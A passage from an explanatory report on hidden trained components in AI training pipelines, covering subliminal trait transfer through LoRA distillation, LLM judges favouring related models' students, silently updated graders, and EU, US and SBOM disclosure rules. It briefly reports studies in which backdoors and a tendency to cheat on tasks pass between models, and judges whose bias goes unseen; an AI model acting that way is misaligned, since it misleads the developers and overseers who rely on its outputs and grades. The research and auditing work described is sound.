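Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found two further limits. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to adjust them:

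$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin the two trained matrices are, and $\alpha$ scales the adjustment they make. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Traits passed on best at middling ranks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

The wording of the system prompt also mattered. One group of student models was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, under a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the students mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers. Without a system prompt in testing, they did so in about 13%, not far above the 8.9% baseline.

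*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely mechanism. The prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and training on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. The same direction has different effects in different models, which would explain why traits don't pass between unrelated ones. In the experiments, traits spread with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. This is another example of entanglement, because the choice between two fully reviewable update rules can decide whether a trait spreads.

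Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training, so that limit seems fairly well established for small open models. It may not hold everywhere, because Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not publish.

Later experiments found that more kinds of behaviour can transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new fine-tuning tasks and a method that detects and prevents it without harming task performance. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports transfer of better letter counting, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to cheat on tasks, but warns that the effect depends on the exact setup.

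Among real pipelines, the evidence applies most directly to those where a developer uses LoRA to fine-tune a model on text from a closely related model. A Qwen model that learns from DeepSeek's R1 is probably safe from this effect, because the two have different base models. None of these experiments covers the hypothetical chain, where A only selects pages and doesn't write them.

### Judges that favour their relatives' students

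Relatedness between a judge model and the model it grades also affects the grade. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that the student of model $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge. The preference leakage score for two models is

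$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar{w}_i}{\bar{w}_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-\bar{w}_j}{\bar{w}_j}\right), \qquad \bar{w}_i=\frac{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}{2}, \quad \bar{w}_j=\frac{w_{jj}+w_{ji}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The table shows the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student.

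| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row is closest to the invented chain. The judge's preferences were almost as strong after an extra generation of training, so checking only the data's immediate source would not be enough.

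The score was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama, at −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. That could mean either that neither judge was biased or that both had the same bias, because the score only measures how far two judges differ.

Style seems to account for much of the effect. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. Bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. It was also much smaller, at 5.2%, when the students learned from the judge's choices between pairs of answers instead of copying its answers.

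### A grader that changes while the code stays the same

Many pipelines send text over the internet to a provider's grader, which returns a score. The provider can replace the grader model without any change to the developer's code. Similarly, a colleague can replace a filter by saving a retrained version under the old file name.

Perspective API, a hosted classifier that many researchers use to measure how toxic a model's text is, has given different scores to the same text over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted a well-known set of prompts that the API had first scored by 2020. The number it classed as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored saved outputs from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time and keeps the old scores. One OpenAI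 model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. The researchers found no announcement that would explain shifts this large.

Even a dated model name does not always keep referring to the same model. A commenter in arnaudsm's thread on Hacker News quotes Google's statement that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 03-25 "now points to the most recent version (05-06)". According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, Google later redirected the 05-06 version as well. These were preview models, and Google announced the first change, but a program that called the old name would have kept running with a different model.

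*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months to find out how common such changes are. The researchers sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers looked for shifts in their averages. At six of the providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per model per year. Some may have been changes to chips or serving software rather than weights, and the researchers had no provider records to check against.

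Replacing a judge model with a newer version can substantially change which work it ranks highest. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new versions replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Much of that is noise, since running the same version twice also changes the list, but the version change itself added 12 to 35 percentage points. In the worst case, after a minor update to Mistral Small, the judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote sensible, specific comments on each one, so someone reading the comments would not have noticed the problem.

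An LLM judge can become either stricter or more lenient when its model is updated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity shifted in all five updates it tested on essays. For one Claude model, agreement with the reference marks rose after one update and fell after the next.

### How much the usual safeguards catch

Developers can reasonably respond to these problems by testing a new judge on examples with known answers, keeping its version fixed, combining judges from several model families, and having people check a sample of the judgments. Researchers have measured some of these safeguards better than others.

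Testing a judge before using it is the best-supported precaution. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 calls to the new judge on proposals that human reviewers have already assessed, to distinguish three kinds of failure. Suppose the old judge scored three proposals 4, 6 and 8. If the new judge scores them 5, 7 and 9, the developer can subtract a point from each score. If it scores them 7, 5 and 8, no formula based on the old scores will reliably fix the order, and the developer has to score everything again. If it scores them 6, 6 and 6, it is useless for this job because it can't tell the proposals apart.

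They set the thresholds for this test after seeing much of their data, then tried it on two further pairs of hosted models. It correctly indicated that the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 needed recalibration. The two versions had put 33% of a larger set of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. Recalibration reduced this to 19%, which left more than half of the disagreement in place.

Pinning works best when the developer stores the judge's weights. For hosted models, pinning depends on the provider. According to *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), OpenAI offered dated versions in spring 2026, while Anthropic and Google did not. Where pinning isn't available, monitoring the model for changes can partly substitute for it. The method Chauvin and colleagues used costs about 14 cents a year per model, but only 23% of the models they could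 reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, return the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for these probabilities by finding prompts whose answers shift noticeably after even a tiny change to the model.

A pinned judge can still become less accurate if the answers it grades change, as they do when a target model improves. *PromptOps* (2026) found that repeatedly adjusting the judge's instructions can restore its agreement with people, though the results depend on the judge and on when the adjustments happen.

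The evidence for mixing judges from different model families is mostly indirect. Li and colleagues measured pairs of judges, not panels. If a related judge gives its student 62% of the wins and two unrelated judges each give it 50%, the average is 54%, which removes two-thirds of the bias. This calculation assumes that the unrelated judges are neutral, but judges that learned from similar data may share a bias that averaging can't remove.

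Human labels helped in one experiment. When GPT-4 judged answers that people had already compared, it wrongly chose its own student's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other one. Adjusting its scores using a separate held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Changing its prompt or paraphrasing the answers didn't help.

Human spot checks are weakest against rare or invisible problems. If a fault affects 1% of documents, a person who checks 100 at random has a 37% chance of seeing no faulty ones. Checking more documents would not help with subliminal learning, because the number sequences look normal. The developer has to test the student model itself, preferably with the system prompt from its training, since the wolf-loving students seemed almost normal without it.

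## How can an outsider find out which trained models a pipeline used?

Nobody can test a trained component or pin its version without knowing that it exists. Someone with access to the developer's code can find many of them by searching for a few kinds of clue. Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes, and few official forms have a field for a filter or a grader.

### Searching the repository

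This invented configuration for a data-cleaning step contains several clues:

```yaml
clean_web_pages:
  gpus: 8
  min_words: 80
  scorer: storage/models/q7.bin
  keep_above: 0.018
  second_opinion: https://models.internal/judge
```

Weight files are the easiest place to start. A reviewer can search for file extensions often used for weights, such as `.bin`, `.pt` and `.safetensors`, and for functions that load models. Here the search would find `q7.bin`. It would miss a model that the program downloads under a neutral name, and a small model exported as ordinary code, like PyTorch's decision trees. It would also miss filters that someone else ran. A developer who trains on a downloaded copy of FineWeb-Edu relies on the dataset's classifier for every page, but that classifier may appear nowhere in the developer's repository. The reviewer therefore also has to look up how the makers of each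 dataset chose its contents.

An outsider can next search for calls to hosted models. Signs of these calls include web addresses, access keys, providers' software libraries and files of instructions in English. The last line of the configuration is an example, though the address doesn't show which model answers. This search fails if an earlier job saved the scores, because the training script then just reads a column called `quality` from a table.

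The third clue is hardware. A cleaning job that requests eight GPUs may well be running a neural network, since simple steps like counting words don't need them. But hardware wouldn't reveal a filter like DCLM's, which uses fastText and runs on ordinary processors. GPU use can also be a false alarm, because some teams use GPUs to remove duplicates, which doesn't require a trained model.

Thresholds can suggest that a pipeline used a trained model even when the hardware doesn't. The setting `min_words: 80` counts words, but `keep_above: 0.018` has no unit, and someone probably chose that number after looking at a model's scores. A filter that keeps the top tenth of pages may also use a model without having such a number in its code. Some numbers without units, including Muon's constants, don't indicate a trained model.

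Finally, a reviewer should search the pipeline's libraries for large data files and long tables of unexplained numbers. This works for open-source libraries, but in a closed library such as cuBLAS, the numbers that make up the trained recommender are part of the compiled file and look like any other data. NVIDIA's documentation is much better evidence of the recommender than anything a reviewer is likely to find in the file.

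Running the pipeline on a few hundred documents and recording every file it opens and every machine it contacts would catch some model downloads and hidden model calls. It can't reveal a model that was used only before the data reached the pipeline.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to publish a summary of their training content using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Office can enforce this from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

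Whether an auxiliary model belongs in the summary depends on what it does. The section on synthetic data covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", and its examples include AI feedback in reinforcement learning. A language model that grades answers therefore probably has to appear. The developer must name it if it is a general-purpose model available on the market, and otherwise give some information about it. It is less clear whether a reward model trained on human comparisons has to appear, because the template puts human-generated data for reinforcement learning in a different section.

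Quality classifiers fall outside the requirement. The synthetic-data section excludes the use of AI models to "clean or enrich data". A later section mentions "model-based classifiers" as a way to remove illegal content, but it excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", and quality classifiers select data for that purpose. A developer might therefore have to mention a classifier that removes terrorist material but not one that removes news articles because of their style.

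Outsiders have one indirect way to find a quality classifier, which is to look at the public datasets a developer discloses. Developers must identify each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type in the training set. If they used only part of a dataset, they must also describe their general approach to selecting that part. A developer who trained on FineWeb-Edu would have to name it, and an outsider could then read about its classifier elsewhere. A developer who privately ran the same classifier on plain FineWeb would name only FineWeb, and could perhaps describe the approach as "keeping educational pages". The template has no similar field for how developers select from pages they crawled themselves.

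### What regulators can see

Two annexes to the AI Act cover more detailed documentation. Annex XI sets out what providers must prepare for the authorities, and Annex XII sets out what they must give to companies that build products on their models. Providers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to meet both sets of duties. The code's transparency chapter covers Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI, while a separate chapter covers the extra duties for models that pose systemic risks (European Commission, 2025).

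Developers who sign the code fill in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. One field covers how the developer obtained and selected data, including "methods and resources used to annotate data". A quality classifier is a method of selecting data, and a language model that labels pages is a resource for annotating it, so both seem to belong there. The "model dependencies" field is less useful because it covers only models that the developer modified or fine-tuned to make the target model.

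But the form doesn't clearly require their names, versions or thresholds. It recommends about 300 words for the whole field, and "we used a trained classifier to select high-quality pages" might be enough. Graders fit best in the description of the training process, which includes what the developer designed the model to optimise for. The form's sample answer for that field mentions the Adam optimizer but no filter or grader.

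The public sees neither answer. Developers give them to the AI Office or national authorities only on request, under confidentiality rules. Companies that build on the model receive a general description of how the developer processed the data, in line with the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which requires information on "curation methodologies". The form's example is filtering out advertisements, which a developer could do with a written rule or a trained model.

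### US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 focuses on catastrophic risks. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for new models, summaries of their risk assessments. These documents might mention a grader, but the law does not specifically require developers to list the models used for training data or rewards.

A separate California law on training data, AB 2013, comes closer by requiring developers of generative AI to disclose whether they cleaned or processed their datasets, for what purpose, and whether they used synthetic data. But a developer could probably comply by reporting that it filtered web pages for quality, without saying that it used a trained model to filter them.

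### Inventories of software and models

Companies already use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program, to check whether a newly discovered security flaw affects them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations updated their SBOM guidance in July 2026. The new version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, defines a dependency as a component that is "necessary for the operation" of another. A chatbot runs without the classifier that chose its training text, so the classifier doesn't count as a dependency. Even an SBOM for the pipeline's own software could omit the classifier's weights, because SBOM authors may leave out files that aren't code.

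CISA's guidance adds no fields for AI and refers readers to a May 2026 document by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which comes closest to covering auxiliary models. For each dataset, it recommends listing the "software used to create, modify and maintain the dataset", and its examples include "labeling tools, filtering tools". A quality classifier clearly fits, and so does the language model that labelled its training pages.

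Graders are harder to identify. The G7 document's field for training methods covers techniques such as GRPO but doesn't mention the model that assigns the rewards. The document also covers a model's lineage, but its examples are models used for fine-tuning or distillation, so a judge that only gave scores could be left out. Developers aren't required to use the document.

Developers usually write these inventories in one of two standard formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. SPDX 3.0 has a set of fields for AI, but SPDX's *AI* lists only two conditions for conforming to it, and both concern licences. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* describes a free-text field that can include the source, quality and pre-processing of the training data. That field and the ones for pre-processing and decision thresholds are all optional in SPDX's list of properties. An inventory can therefore meet both conditions without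 mentioning any filters, labellers or graders.

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* has a better place for them, a "formulation" field that describes how someone produced a component. "AI/ML model training" is one of its examples. The field, which is also optional, divides the process into workflows, tasks and steps, so a developer could record a filter or a judge at the step that used it. Two other fields are easy to misread. "Tools" lists the tools that produced the inventory, not those that produced the model. In the example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, "ancestors" contains the earlier model that a text-to-speech system was built on, not a model used for filtering or grading.

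The formats can hold the information, but developers need a reason to supply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) argues that pressure has to come from customers' contracts, procurement rules and regulation as well as from better tools. A large customer could insist on a list of every filter and grader, but a member of the public lacks that leverage.

Omissions are also hard to detect. A digital signature shows who wrote an inventory and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is complete. CISA suggests using tools that analyse compiled programs to find unlisted components. This can work for a library inside a program, but a target model's weights contain no copy of the classifier that filtered its training data.

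### An entry for a quality classifier

Here is what a useful entry might look like for classifier B, the invented filter that learned to predict model A's scores.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | quality-b, version 2.1 |
| Hash of the weights file | SHA-256: 9f2c…e41a (shortened) |
| Use | Scores English web pages; the pipeline drops those below the threshold |
| Label source | model-a, dated version, with the instructions in `marking.txt` |
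| Hash of model-a | Unknown, because the provider hosts it |
| Training data | 400,000 pages sampled at random from the January crawl |
| Threshold | 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 5; keeps 8% of the crawl |
| Evaluation | On 1,000 test pages, scores average 0.4 points below human marks |
| Known bias | Keeps 10% of formal explanations and 5% of chatty ones |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Retraining the classifier changes the hash even if the file name stays the same, so anyone comparing two entries can see that the model is different. The hash doesn't show what changed, so the entry also needs evaluation results.

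The threshold should be reported with both its scale and the share of pages kept. The share is useful even to someone without the weights, because a jump from 8% to 15% after an update would be a reason to investigate.

The label source connects B to model A, so a reader could discover that two apparently independent datasets depend on the same labeller. The last line would have revealed the bias against chatty pages that the code review missed. Developers are less likely to have that line than any of the others, because someone first has to think to test for the bias.

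The entry for model A's hash follows a rule in CISA's guidance that the author should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. The distinction would be valuable here because an outsider could tell whether the developer can't identify the exact model either or has withheld something the outsider can ask about.

In CycloneDX, B would be a component of the type `machine-learning-model`. According to the documentation of SBoM, a software library that works with the format, such components should have a model card, which describes a model's uses, training and limitations. Under the G7 guidance, B would be one of the filtered dataset's software dependencies.

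### Reasons for secrecy

Developers withhold these details mainly because their data recipes are trade secrets. The European Commission accepted this reason when it designed its template, which protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". The concern is reasonable, since the choice of good examples mattered a great deal in the DCLM experiments, and a competitor who learned which ones worked could avoid a lot of trial and error.

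The other reason is that people could game a filter they know about. Anyone with a copy of a classifier can keep rewriting an advertisement until it passes. Secrecy only partly prevents this, because people without access to the classifier can still raise a text's score with a simple rewrite in the style of Wikipedia.

These arguments are strongest for the weights, the training examples and perhaps the exact threshold. They are much weaker for the classifier's existence, name, version and hash. Nobody can rebuild a model from its hash or use the hash to test an advertisement. A developer could publish those details and give the rest to a regulator or auditor in confidence, much as the EU's form already separates what companies and authorities receive. The auditor could then hash the model file and check that the result matches the published hash.

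This reply is weaker when the classifier is public. A spammer who learns that a pipeline used FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, can download it and practise on it. Naming a private model such as quality-b avoids that risk but gives outsiders less information. They could count the trained models in the pipeline and notice when one changed, but they would need evaluation results or access to the model to learn which pages it drops.
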